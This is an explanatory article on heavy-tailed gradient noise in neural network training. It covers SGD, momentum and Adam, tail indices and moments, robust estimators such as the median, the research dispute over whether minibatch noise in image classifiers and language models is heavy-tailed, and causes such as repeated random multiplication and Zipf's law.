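# Heavy-tailed gradient noise and robust training on mislabelled data and outliers

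## Minibatch gradients, averages and heavy tails

Heavy-tailed gradient noise is random error in a neural network's training signal that takes extreme values far more often than a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution allows. Robust training methods prevent a few such values, or a few bad data points, from having too much influence on the result. The two subjects are connected because training relies on averages over small random batches of examples, and a single extreme value can dominate an average.

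### One training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as w. For each training example i, a loss function fᵢ(w) measures how far the network's output misses the target recorded for that example. Training looks for weights that make the mean loss over all n examples small:

f(w) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w)

The gradient ∇f(w) is the list of slopes of this loss, one slope per weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so an optimiser steps the opposite way. Computing it exactly means running every example through the network, which is too slow to do at each step on a large data set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws b examples at random, the minibatch, and averages only their gradients:

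gₜ = (1/b) Σ ∇fᵢ(wₜ), summed over the minibatch

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move for a gradient of a given size. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes large-scale machine learning as a setting where the stochastic gradient method has traditionally been central and conventional gradient methods typically falter.

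Gradient noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient at the same weights, gₜ − ∇f(wₜ). It averages to zero over the random choice of batch. It is distinct from noise in the data, because a mislabelled example belongs to the training set and so contributes to the full gradient too. Computing the gradient on the whole data set eliminates gradient noise but still includes every wrong label.

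### Momentum and Adam

Most optimisers in practical use also average over time. Momentum replaces the current gradient with an exponential moving average of past ones, which Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, write as

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ

With β = 0.9 the newest gradient gets a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on.

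Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps two such averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ, and then takes the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

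Adam's suggested defaults are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero. On the first step, Adam divides the gradient by its own absolute value, so each weight moves by almost exactly η whatever the gradient's size. Later steps usually stay within about η, but with the defaults, a weight's step can reach about 3.2η when its gradient becomes nonzero after being zero at every earlier step.

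That exception matters for rare features. Kingma and Ba trained a classifier on film reviews, each represented by which of 10,000 words it contains. The weight for an uncommon word gets no gradient from most batches, then a useful one when a review contains that word. Adam converged faster than SGD with momentum on this task because dividing by the square root of a small v̂ₜ enlarges the update from the rare gradient.

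### How much heavier a heavy tail is

Under a Gaussian, the chance of a large value falls faster than exponentially with its size. Under a power law it falls only as a power:

P(|X| > x) ≈ C x^(−α) for large x

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Nolan (2018), in *Stable Distributions*, compares the Gaussian with the Cauchy distribution, a similar-looking bell curve whose tail index is 1. Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom has a tail index of 2, so its tails are between those two in heaviness. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares it with the Gaussian at ten scale units. The probabilities below are for one side only. The unit is the standard deviation for the Gaussian and the scale parameter for the other two, which have no finite standard deviation.

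| Distance from the centre | Gaussian | Student-t, α = 2 | Cauchy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 in 740 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 53 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 units | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 203 | 1 in 32 |

A Gaussian value at least ten units from zero is too rare to appear in any training run. Under the Cauchy law, about one draw in sixteen is that far out. Doubling the distance to twenty units halves the probability under the Cauchy law and quarters it under the Student-t law, because their tail exponents are 1 and 2.

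The tail index also decides which averages exist. The p-th moment of X is the mean of |X|^p, so the second moment governs the variance. For a power law the p-th moment is finite only when p is below α, because otherwise the growth of |X|^p outruns the thinning of the tail. It follows that:

- with α at or below 1, even the mean does not exist;
- with α above 1 and up to 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite;
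- with α above 2, both are finite, though higher moments may not be.

The meaning of α = 2 depends on the family of distributions. In the "stable" family, which Nolan covers, it denotes the Gaussian, whose moments are all finite, whereas a Student-t distribution with α = 2 has infinite variance. Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, define the tail index as the upper limit of the orders p for which the pth moment is finite. They also use "heavy-tailed" more loosely, for any tail that decays more slowly than an exponential. This includes the lognormal distribution, whose moments are all finite and which therefore has no finite tail index.

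Proofs about optimisers rarely assume an exact power law. They assume a moment order p, with p above 1 and at most 2, for which the noise satisfies

E‖gₜ − ∇f(wₜ)‖^p ≤ σ^p

for some constant σ. At p = 2 this is the classical assumption of bounded variance. Noise with a tail index of 1.5 satisfies it for p = 1.4 but not for p = 1.5, and noise with a tail index of 3 satisfies it for p = 2. Papers often call p itself the tail index, as Yamada and colleagues do, but α describes the noise, whereas p is only what a proof asks of it.

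*Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2025) discusses an example of SGD under noise with infinite variance. Take the loss f(w) = w²/2 and start at its minimum, w = 0. The true gradient there is zero, so the first step consists of noise alone and moves w to −η times the noise, where η is the step size. The expected loss is then η²/2 times the noise's second moment, which is infinite. Fatkhullin and colleagues call the example fairly artificial, and I agree, although it appears to prove that SGD is useless under such noise unless something caps the step, as clipping does.

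The loss after that one step is nearly always small, and the infinite expectation comes entirely from very rare outcomes. If distance from the minimum is measured by its p-th power instead of its square, the expectation is finite, which makes it possible to prove that plain SGD converges on convex problems.

### What a larger batch buys

The usual reason for expecting Gaussian gradient noise is the central limit theorem. The suitably scaled sum of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance approaches a Gaussian. A minibatch gradient is an average of such draws, and theorists long modelled its noise as Gaussian. The error of the average shrinks as 1/√b, where b is the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the noise.

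In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) questioned the assumption that gradient noise has finite variance. If the variance is infinite, a generalised central limit theorem applies, and scaled sums can converge only to stable distributions. If individual draws have power-law tails with tail index α between 1 and 2, the limit has the same α, so averaging does not make the noise Gaussian, however large the batch.

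The noise also shrinks more slowly as the batch grows. The spread of a sum of b such draws grows as b^(1/α), so the spread of their average scales as b^(1/α − 1). Halving the noise takes a batch eight times as large at α = 1.5, and 64 times as large at α = 1.2. At α = 1 no batch size helps, since the average of a thousand Cauchy draws is as scattered as a single draw. Yamada and colleagues use the moment assumption alone to get a matching result, that the p-th moment of the minibatch noise is at most a constant times σ^p / b^(p−1), which at p = 2 becomes the familiar σ²/b.

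Minibatch gradient noise cannot have infinite variance when the training set is finite and the weights are fixed, because there are only finitely many possible minibatches. Jiao and Keller-Ressel give the covariance of the noise, which falls as 1/b, where b is the batch size. The power law models the range of noise sizes that occur in training, and its predictions hold until the batch is large enough for the upper limit on noise size to matter. Researchers still dispute whether real networks produce such heavy tails.

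Averages can settle slowly even when the variance is finite. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) measures how fast they settle at realistic sample sizes. By Taleb's figures, averaging 100 draws from a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 2.25 cuts the typical error to about a seventh of that of a single draw, compared with a tenth for a Gaussian. The central limit theorem applies to both distributions, but a batch of 100 may be too small for its approximation to be accurate.

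### One value in ten

Suppose a network has a single weight, and in a minibatch of ten examples, nine gradients equal 1 and the tenth equals −50. Their mean is (9 − 50)/10 = −4.1, so an update with learning rate η raises the weight by 4.1η, although nine of the ten examples would each lower it by η on their own. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.

Averaging over time does not remove the problem. Suppose the gradient has been 1 for many steps and then a single gradient of −50 arrives. With β = 0.9, momentum becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50), which is again −4.1. Even if every later gradient is 1, the weight moves the wrong way for 16 steps in a row. Adam makes these steps smaller by dividing by √v. The outlier raises v from 1 to about 3.5, so the first wrong step is about 2.2η long. But v decays slowly, and a hundred steps later Adam still moves at only 55% of its earlier pace.

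*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five length measurements near 6.3, whose mean is 6.29. If one is mistakenly recorded as 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65, while the median is 6.28. The standard deviation also rises, from 0.035 to 25.41, so the bad reading lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below the usual cut-off of 2.5. With five readings, no value can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. A test based on the mean and standard deviation can therefore miss an outlier that distorts both.

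The breakdown point puts a number on this fragility. It is the largest share of the values that an adversary could replace with anything at all and still be unable to drag the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is zero, since one value is enough. The median of ten values withstands four replacements but not five, and for large samples its breakdown point approaches one half. No reasonable estimator does better, because beyond one half the bad values are the majority. (Conventions differ slightly. Rousseeuw and Hubert count the smallest share that ruins the estimate, which makes the figure for the mean 1/n.)

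On Gaussian data, the median's variance is about πσ²/2n, compared with σ²/n for the mean (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026), so the median needs about 57% more data for the same precision. Real gradients are also vectors with one entry per weight, and *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that there is no natural notion of a median in two or more dimensions.

A more serious difficulty is that we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the −50 should count. If it is genuine, and one in ten examples across the whole data set is like it, the full gradient is −4.1, so the mean is right and using the median would move the weight in the wrong direction.

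An ordinary, correctly labelled example can produce an extreme gradient, because the gradient's size also depends on the network's weights. In a tiny network with output w₁w₂x, for instance, the gradient for w₁ contains w₂ as a factor. With the same error, that gradient is fifty times as large when w₂ is 50 as when w₂ is 1.

A wrong gradient can have a normal size. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 40%. Under the usual classification loss, the photograph pushes the score for "dog" up exactly as hard as a real dog picture with the same probability would, so a limit on gradient size can't separate the two.

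Some rare gradients are correct. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars in one cluster against their surface temperature. Most of the stars lie along an upward-sloping band, but four giants lie far to one side. The giants make a least-squares line, which minimises the mean squared error, slope downwards. A robust fit follows the band and leaves the giants far from the line. All four giants are accurate observations of a different kind of star, so whether the robust fit is an improvement depends on what the line is for.

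## Are minibatch gradients heavy-tailed? The measurements and the dispute

In image classifiers trained with large enough batches, gradient noise is often close to Gaussian. In language models its tails are clearly heavier, but the measurements don't establish whether they follow a power law. Researchers disagreed for several years about whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed, largely because they used the term for different quantities.

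The gradient noise of a network with frozen weights can be arranged in a table with one row per weight and one column per minibatch. Each row shows how one weight's gradient varies between minibatches, which is the randomness that SGD adds. A column, which compares different weights on the same minibatch, can look heavy-tailed merely because some weights always have noisier gradients than others, even if every row is Gaussian.

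### Tail indices near 1

Şimşekli and colleagues made the case for infinite variance with two kinds of image classifier. Their fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, had 2 to 10 layers and up to 1,024 units per layer. They trained these on either MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. The other was AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100. They used plain SGD throughout and estimated the tail index every 100 steps.

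The estimate assumes that every entry of the noise vector follows the same symmetric stable distribution, with one α and one scale for all weights. Adding K₁ independent draws from such a distribution multiplies their spread by K₁^(1/α), which is √K₁ for a Gaussian and K₁ for a Cauchy distribution. The estimator takes a long list of numbers Xᵢ, cuts it into blocks of K₁, and adds up each block to get a sum Yⱼ. It then measures how much larger the sums are than the single numbers, on a logarithmic scale:

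1/α̂ = (mean of log|Yⱼ| − mean of log|Xᵢ|) / log K₁

Şimşekli and colleagues made the list by dividing the training set into minibatches, computing the noise vector of each, and joining the vectors end to end. The list runs down the first column of the table, then the second, and so on. When a network has many more weights than a block has numbers, nearly every block adds up the noise values of different weights on the same minibatch.

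With batches of 500, α̂ was between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. For AlexNet, it settled between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was wide enough to perform reasonably well. Larger batches did not raise the index, which stayed almost constant in two-layer networks and moved within a small range in four-layer ones. Averaging over more examples should have pushed noise with finite variance towards a Gaussian, where α = 2, so the small change looked like strong evidence for a stable law.

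A stable law would also have explained why SGD seems more likely to settle in wide valleys of the loss, because such noise lets it leave a narrow valley in a single jump, however deep the valley is. In a nine-layer network, the index fell for roughly the first 1,000 steps, and accuracy dropped suddenly when the index reached its lowest point. Şimşekli and colleagues interpreted this as a jump, but they could not tell whether SGD had landed in a different valley or in a better part of the same one.

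### How Gaussian noise can produce the same index

Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, raised two objections to this use of the estimator. The estimator is guaranteed to work only on α-stable data, so its result is not evidence that the data are α-stable. It also requires entries that are independent and identically distributed, and the gradient entries of a network with far more weights than it needs are not. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, add that using a single index for all weights assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction.

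The problems these objections identify have a large effect on the estimates. For a network with a million weights, with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images divided into 100 batches of 500, the list has 10⁸ entries. Each block has 10⁴, because Şimşekli and colleagues chose K₁ close to the square root of the list's length. If all the noise is Gaussian and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of the weights and 100 for the remaining 1%, scattered evenly through the network, a block's sum has a standard deviation of about 1,005. It would be √K₁ = 100 if every weight's noise had a standard deviation of 1. The estimator therefore gives α̂ = 1.34, even though every row of the table is exactly Gaussian.

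With batches of 5,000 instead, every noise value shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out of the formula. Only the block length changes, which moves α̂ from 1.34 to 1.28, slightly further from the Gaussian value. So the finding that batch size hardly matters is as consistent with Gaussian noise of unequal strength as with a stable law.

Correlation between weights lowers the estimate too. If all the entries in a block were identical, their sum would be K₁ times one entry, and α̂ would be exactly 1 whatever their distribution. An index of 1.1 from pooled weights is therefore very weak evidence about the tails along a row, though none of this proves that the noise in the original experiments was Gaussian.

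### Testing across minibatches

Panigrahi and colleagues tested the minibatch variation more directly. At every hundredth training step they drew 1,000 minibatches of the same size as the training batch, computed their noise vectors, and projected each vector onto 1,000 random directions. Each direction gave 1,000 numbers, one per minibatch, which they checked for Gaussianity with two standard tests, Shapiro–Wilk and Anderson–Darling. On artificial data from stable distributions, the tests correctly rejected the Gaussian for α between about 0.2 and 1.8, so they should also have rejected it for noise with an α of 1.1.

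Whether the noise looked Gaussian depended strongly on batch size. For ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096. With batches of 256 it looked Gaussian early in training but not later, and with batches of 32 it never looked Gaussian. Panigrahi and colleagues saw the same tendency in other image networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

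Noise at batch size 4,096 passed as Gaussian, so noise at 32 more likely has finite variance but averages too few examples for the central limit theorem to make it close to Gaussian. If noise at 32 followed a stable law with infinite variance, noise at 4,096 would follow one with the same α, because averaging doesn't change α.

The method can miss some heavy tails, though. The noise along each random direction is a weighted sum over all the gradient's entries, so extremes confined to a few entries can disappear in it. A sample of 1,000 minibatches also contains little information about events that happen once in 10,000 minibatches.

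### The same table, read both ways

Xie and colleagues built the table by computing the gradients of thousands of minibatches with the weights fixed, then applied the same tests to its columns and rows. To test for a power law, they fitted one to the 1,000 largest values and measured the greatest gap between the fit and the data (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). To test for a Gaussian, they picked 100 values at random and checked how skewed they were and how heavy their tails were.

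One of their networks was LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,006 weights. They tested it on CIFAR-10 before any training, using 5,000 minibatches of 100 images. Of the columns, which each hold the gradients across weights for one minibatch, 81.8% passed as power laws and 0.3% as Gaussian. Of the rows, which each hold one weight's gradients across minibatches, 66.8% passed as Gaussian and none as power laws. After training, 69.2% of columns still passed as power laws and 56.6% of rows as Gaussian.

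For an untrained LeNet on MNIST, they repeated the tests at several batch sizes:

| Batch size | Rows passing as Gaussian | Rows passing as a power law | Columns passing as a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 0.07% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 28.5% | 0.25% | 65.3% |
| 30 | 50.9% | 0.16% | 68.9% |
| 100 | 65.1% | 0.08% | 76.6% |
| 300 | 74.5% | 0.03% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.5% | 0.04% | 90.6% |

Larger batches bring the noise along the rows closer to a Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts. They do not have this effect down the columns, because averaging over more examples does not make all weights equally noisy.

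However, a pass is only weak evidence that the noise is Gaussian, because 100 values contain so few extremes that moderately heavy-tailed noise will often pass too. Failures are more informative, because only about 5% of truly Gaussian rows would fail at the significance level that Xie and colleagues used. Even with batches of 1,000, a quarter of LeNet's weights fail. These rows also fail the test for a power law, and Xie and colleagues do not explain what distribution they follow.

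ResNet18's gradient noise looks much closer to Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, 93.4% of its weights passed the Gaussianity test, and the average p-value was 0.495, where Gaussian noise would give about 0.5. But memory limited this experiment to 200 minibatches. The power-law test therefore had to fit all 200 values instead of only the largest ones, so even a distribution with an ordinary centre and a power-law tail would probably fail it.

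Xie and colleagues make two mistakes that could confuse a reader. First, they write that a p-value above 0.05 rejects the Gaussian, when a p-value below 0.05 does. They apply the correct rule to their results. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.337 along the rows, where they count most weights as Gaussian, and about 0.001 down the columns, where they count almost none as Gaussian. Second, they group Panigrahi and colleagues with the researchers who tested across weights, although each of Panigrahi and colleagues' tests compared 1,000 minibatches along one fixed direction. Elsewhere they cite the same work more fairly, as evidence that noise is roughly Gaussian at batch sizes of 128 and above.

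Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, had already found this contrast in AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The noise looked Gaussian across minibatches, both at the start of training and after 5,000 steps, but heavy-tailed across the weights within one minibatch.

Some of the original evidence does concern variation between minibatches. Şimşekli and colleagues plotted a histogram of the lengths of AlexNet's noise vectors on CIFAR-10, and it looked quite unlike their histogram for Gaussian vectors. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others could also explain at least part of this difference. The length of a Gaussian vector hardly varies when it has many equally noisy entries, but it varies a great deal when a few directions dominate.

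Real networks have such dominant directions. When Xie and colleagues ranked the directions of weight space by the variance of the noise along them, the variance fell roughly as a power of the rank. The pattern was much the same on MNIST with correct labels, with 40% or 80% of the labels altered, and with entirely random labels, so a heavy-tailed column is not evidence of mislabelled data.

### Language models

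Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet50, an image classifier, with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. For each minibatch, they measured the length of the noise vector, ‖gₜ − ∇f(wₜ)‖, so their histograms show variation between minibatches, not between weights. Before any training, ResNet50's noise lengths on ImageNet were close together. BERT's, on Wikipedia and a collection of books, were widely spread, and some were far above the average.

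They also estimated the variance of the gradient from larger and larger samples. The estimate settled for ResNet50, but for BERT it had still not settled as the sample size approached ten million. Infinite variance would produce this result, but so would a finite variance that depends on very rare events.

Either the text or the network's design could cause heavy-tailed noise, so Zhang and colleagues varied both. They compared BERT with a ResNet that they made by removing BERT's attention modules, the parts that let each word draw on the others. They measured each network's gradient noise on Wikipedia text and on artificial Gaussian inputs. BERT's noise was heavy-tailed on both, while the ResNet's was heavy-tailed on Wikipedia and Gaussian on the artificial inputs. In this experiment, either attention or real text was enough to produce heavy-tailed noise.

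BERT's noise also became more concentrated as training went on, while ResNet50's hardly changed. A measurement taken before training can therefore overstate how heavy-tailed BERT's noise is later.

In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to models that generate text. They trained nanoGPT, a compact version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, on C4, a large collection of web text. Before training, they picked weights at random and plotted the noise in each one's gradient across minibatches. This is the row reading, under which most of LeNet's weights passed as Gaussian, but in nanoGPT the extremes were plainly larger than a Gaussian would give.

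Those plots are better evidence than any tail index from the same experiment would be, because Yu and colleagues estimate the index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, which assumes that the noise follows a stable law. An estimate below 2 cannot confirm that assumption. A plot against a Gaussian does not need the assumption, but it cannot distinguish infinite variance from heavy tails with finite variance.

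Yu and colleagues also found that the noise grows roughly in proportion to the gradient, both before training and after 4,000 steps. Pooling noise from different moments of training can therefore produce a heavy-tailed histogram even if the noise at each moment is Gaussian, because large values from periods with large gradients are mixed with small values from quieter periods. Measuring the noise with the weights frozen avoids this problem.

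Researchers have also reported heavy-tailed minibatch noise in fine-tuning, where a trained model receives further training on a narrower task. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, report it in a Bayesian version of fine-tuning that collects many plausible sets of weights instead of a single best one. To limit the computation, they used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. They also cite earlier reports of heavy-tailed noise in CLIP, a model that links images and text, and in fine-tuning ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT.

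Heavy-tailed gradient noise does not by itself explain why Adam trains language models better than SGD, the question Zhang and colleagues set out to answer. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) describes a test in which Kunstner and colleagues removed gradient noise by running both optimisers on the full data set at every step. Adam still did better than SGD.

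### "Infinite variance" with a finite data set

As the previous section noted, minibatch noise cannot have infinite variance when the weights are fixed and the training set is finite. A minibatch gradient is an average of some of the n examples' gradients, so its noise can be no larger than

max over i of ‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f(w)‖

This bound rules out a true power-law tail as well, but we can still ask whether the variance converges as the data set grows. Suppose the sizes of the examples' gradients follow a power law with α = 1.5 up to the largest gradient in the data set. The largest of n gradients then has a size of order n^(1/α), or n^(2/3), and the variance grows in proportion to n^(2/α − 1), or n^(1/3). A thousand times more data therefore gives ten times the variance. The variance is finite for every data set but keeps growing with n, whereas with α = 3 it would converge.

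A tail of this kind would also affect how the noise changes with batch size. However large n is, the largest example would contribute a sizeable share of the total variance. A minibatch of b examples includes that example with a probability of about b/n, so the noise would stay visibly non-Gaussian until the batch was a substantial part of the data set. Panigrahi and colleagues found that ResNet18's noise on CIFAR-10 already passed as Gaussian at a batch size of 4,096, about 8% of the training images. This is evidence against such a tail in that network, and it does not depend on the data set being finite.

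The bound matters less in practice for language models, because their training sets are so large that the most extreme gradient may be far larger than any a training run would typically draw. Zhang and colleagues grant that the variance may be finite in practice, but argue that it can still be too large to be useful. That is a sensible reading of the BERT result. A convergence proof that assumes a finite variance σ² still holds when rare events make σ² enormous, but it then guarantees almost nothing. A bound on a lower moment, with p below 2, may describe the noise better in that case.

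Recent papers also use "unbounded variance" in a different sense. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, measured three OLMo2 language models with 100 million, 600 million and 1 billion weights. They did not train the models. They moved the weights away from their initial values in random directions and estimated the noise variance at each distance, using 32 batches of four sequences. They fitted the results with

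variance ≈ B² × distance^a + G²

and found a = 0.98, 1.38 and 1.49, from the smallest model to the largest. In this formula the variance is finite at every point, but no single bound covers all points. Gaussian noise whose strength depends on the weights would fit it perfectly well. These results show that noise can grow as the weights move, and they leave the shape of its tails open. With 32 batches per point, they could hardly do otherwise.

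Heavy tails can also arise over the course of training, when the weights vary as well as the minibatch. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) tests a theory that predicts the mean and spread of the weights during SGD but ignores finer details of their distribution. It measures the tails of the losses over the first 50 training steps using the Hill index, which estimates α from the largest values in a sample. The theory's errors were larger when the index was lower, meaning the tails were heavier. Because the paper measured losses rather than gradients, and the weights changed during those steps, this result cannot establish whether minibatch gradient noise is heavy-tailed at a single step.

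### What holds for which models and batch sizes

For convolutional and fully connected image classifiers, the evidence that minibatch noise has infinite variance is weak. The tail indices near 1 come from pooling weights with different noise levels, and the noise becomes more Gaussian as batches grow. With batches of 32 or fewer examples, it is often clearly non-Gaussian. With a few hundred, a Gaussian is a fair approximation early in training but can fail later. In ResNet18, the approximation held throughout training with batches of 4,096. Even where it holds overall, it can fail for individual weights, as it does in LeNet.

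There is good evidence that gradient noise across minibatches is heavy-tailed in transformers, the attention-based networks behind BERT and GPT-2, at least before training. Tests on image classifiers are weak evidence about transformers, and Xie and colleagues leave large transformers to future work. The most useful missing experiment would repeat on a language model what Panigrahi and colleagues did with ResNet18, which was to freeze the model at several points in training, increase the batch size, and check whether the noise becomes Gaussian. If the noise became Gaussian at a batch size well below the size of the data set, finite variance would be the natural explanation. If it stayed heavy-tailed at the largest practical batches, the infinite-variance model would be a good approximation for training, even though gradients from a finite data set have finite variance.

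## Why clean data can still give heavy-tailed gradients

Gradients can be heavy-tailed even when every label is right and every input comes from a Gaussian. One cause is SGD itself, which multiplies the weights by a random factor at every step. Other causes are unequal word frequencies and large differences in gradient size between weights and layers. These causes produce different kinds of tails, and researchers disagree about how the tails affect training.

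### Repeated random multiplication

Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts a target y as w times an input a. The loss of one example is ½(aw − y)², and its gradient is a(aw − y). Putting this gradient into the SGD step and collecting the terms that contain w gives

wₜ₊₁ = Mₜwₜ + qₜ

Mₜ = 1 − (η/b) Σ aᵢ² and qₜ = (η/b) Σ aᵢyᵢ, summed over the minibatch

Each step multiplies the weight by a random number M and adds another random number. At a moderate learning rate, M usually lies between −1 and 1, which shrinks the weight. When a batch contains unusually large inputs, M falls below −1, and the step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight further from it than before.

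A factor with only two values shows why this leads to a power law. Suppose each step doubles the weight with probability 1/5 or halves it with probability 4/5, then adds a small random amount. The chance that doublings ever get k ahead of halvings is (1/4)^k, and by then the weight has grown by a factor of 2^k. Doubling the size therefore divides the probability of reaching it by four, which is a power law with α = 2. Without the small added amount, the weight would shrink to zero and stay there.

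For a general random factor, a theorem by the mathematician Harry Kesten gives the tail index as the positive solution of

E|M|^α = 1

provided that the mean of log|M| is negative. In the two-valued example, (1/5) × 2² + (4/5) × (1/2)² is indeed 1. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, applied this theory to least squares and proved that SGD's weights can have infinite variance even when all the data are Gaussian.

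The variance is infinite when E[M²] is 1 or more. If the inputs are standard normal, the sum of b squared inputs has mean b and second moment b² + 2b, so

E[M²] = 1 − 2η + η²(1 + 2/b)

This reaches 1 at η = 2/(1 + 2/b), which is 0.67 for a batch size of 1 and 1.67 for a batch size of 10. Solving Kesten's equation for other values of α shows how the tail gets heavier as the learning rate rises:

| Tail index of the weight | Learning rate at b = 1 | Learning rate at b = 10 |
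|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| 2 (variance becomes infinite) | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 (mean stops existing) | 1.05 | 1.95 |

Full gradient descent on this loss converges at any learning rate below 2, which includes all these rates. At a batch size of 1, the weight still settles into a long-run distribution at rates up to about 2.42, where the mean of log|M| reaches zero, and diverges at higher rates.

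The targets do not appear in Kesten's equation. The only requirement on them is that no single weight fits every example exactly, because otherwise SGD would reach that weight and stop.

The threshold is much lower with many weights. For d weights, batch size b and Gaussian inputs of variance σ², Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues calculate it as 2b/(σ²(d + b + 1)). With 100 weights and σ = 1, the variance becomes infinite at a learning rate of about 0.02 for single examples and 0.18 for batches of 10. In this model σ² is also the curvature of the loss, so sharper minima give heavier tails.

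Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, reached similar results at almost the same time and extended them to other optimisers and to losses with several minima. Their simplest condition is that, wherever the weights are, the next step has some minimum chance of increasing their distance from the optimum by at least a fixed percentage. If the weights still settle into a long-run distribution, that distribution must be heavy-tailed.

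Heavy tails can arise even with a finite data set. Minibatch noise at fixed weights has an upper limit, but a long enough series of expanding steps can take the weights past any distance. However, the power law describes endless training at a constant learning rate, while real training runs are finite and usually lower the rate.

Gradient noise inherits the tail of the weights. In the one-weight model with standard normal inputs, the noise at weight w contains the term

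((1/b) Σ aᵢ² − 1) × w

When w is fixed, all moments of this noise are finite. Over a long run, the distribution of w has tail index α, and since w multiplies the noise, noise pooled from many steps has the same tail index. Random multiplication can therefore explain heavy tails in noise collected during training, but not the tails that Zhang and colleagues measured in BERT before training began.

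Whether ordinary learning rates lead to infinite variance is doubtful even for linear models. Jiao and Keller-Ressel approximated SGD by a continuous process called homogenised SGD, driven by Gaussian noise whose strength grows with the loss. Without regularisation, their upper bound on the tail index is 1 + 2b/(ηL), where L is the curvature in the steepest direction. They then ran SGD a thousand times from different starting points on each of three problems, always with a batch size of 1, where the tails are heaviest. Their bounds put the index at these values:

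- 3.56 to 3.61 for artificial Gaussian data
- 2.48 to 2.91 for images of handwritten digits
- 2.70 to 3.06 for the same images after a random transformation

All of these exceed 2, so the variance is finite. A Student-t distribution fitted the final weights well, while a stable distribution had tails that were much too heavy.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues found tail indices below 1 in simulations with 100 weights, but only when the learning rate was large relative to the batch size. When they replaced SGD with RMSProp, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size as Adam does, most estimates rose to about 2. Their evidence from neural networks is weaker because they treated all the weights in a layer as independent draws from one stable distribution.

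### Rare words and classes

In most texts, the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, which is known as Zipf's law. If a vocabulary of 30,000 words followed this law exactly, the most common word would make up one word in 11, and the thousandth most common about one in 10,900. Words rarer than that would still make up 31% of the text.

A language model may have a weight that is used only for the thousandth most common word, such as one entry of the vector that represents the word at the network's input. Suppose the weight's gradient is 1 whenever the word occurs and 0 otherwise. About 91% of 1,000-word batches do not contain the word. About one batch in 8,300 contains it at least three times, which puts the gradient at least 9.6 standard deviations above its mean, a deviation that Gaussian noise would practically never produce.

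These tails do not follow a power law, and their variance is finite. A larger batch makes them Gaussian, but the batch size required depends on the word. A batch of a million words would contain the thousandth word about 92 times, enough for a fair Gaussian approximation, but the rarest word only about three times. Yu and colleagues attribute the heavy-tailed noise in language models to Zipf's law, which this arithmetic makes plausible.

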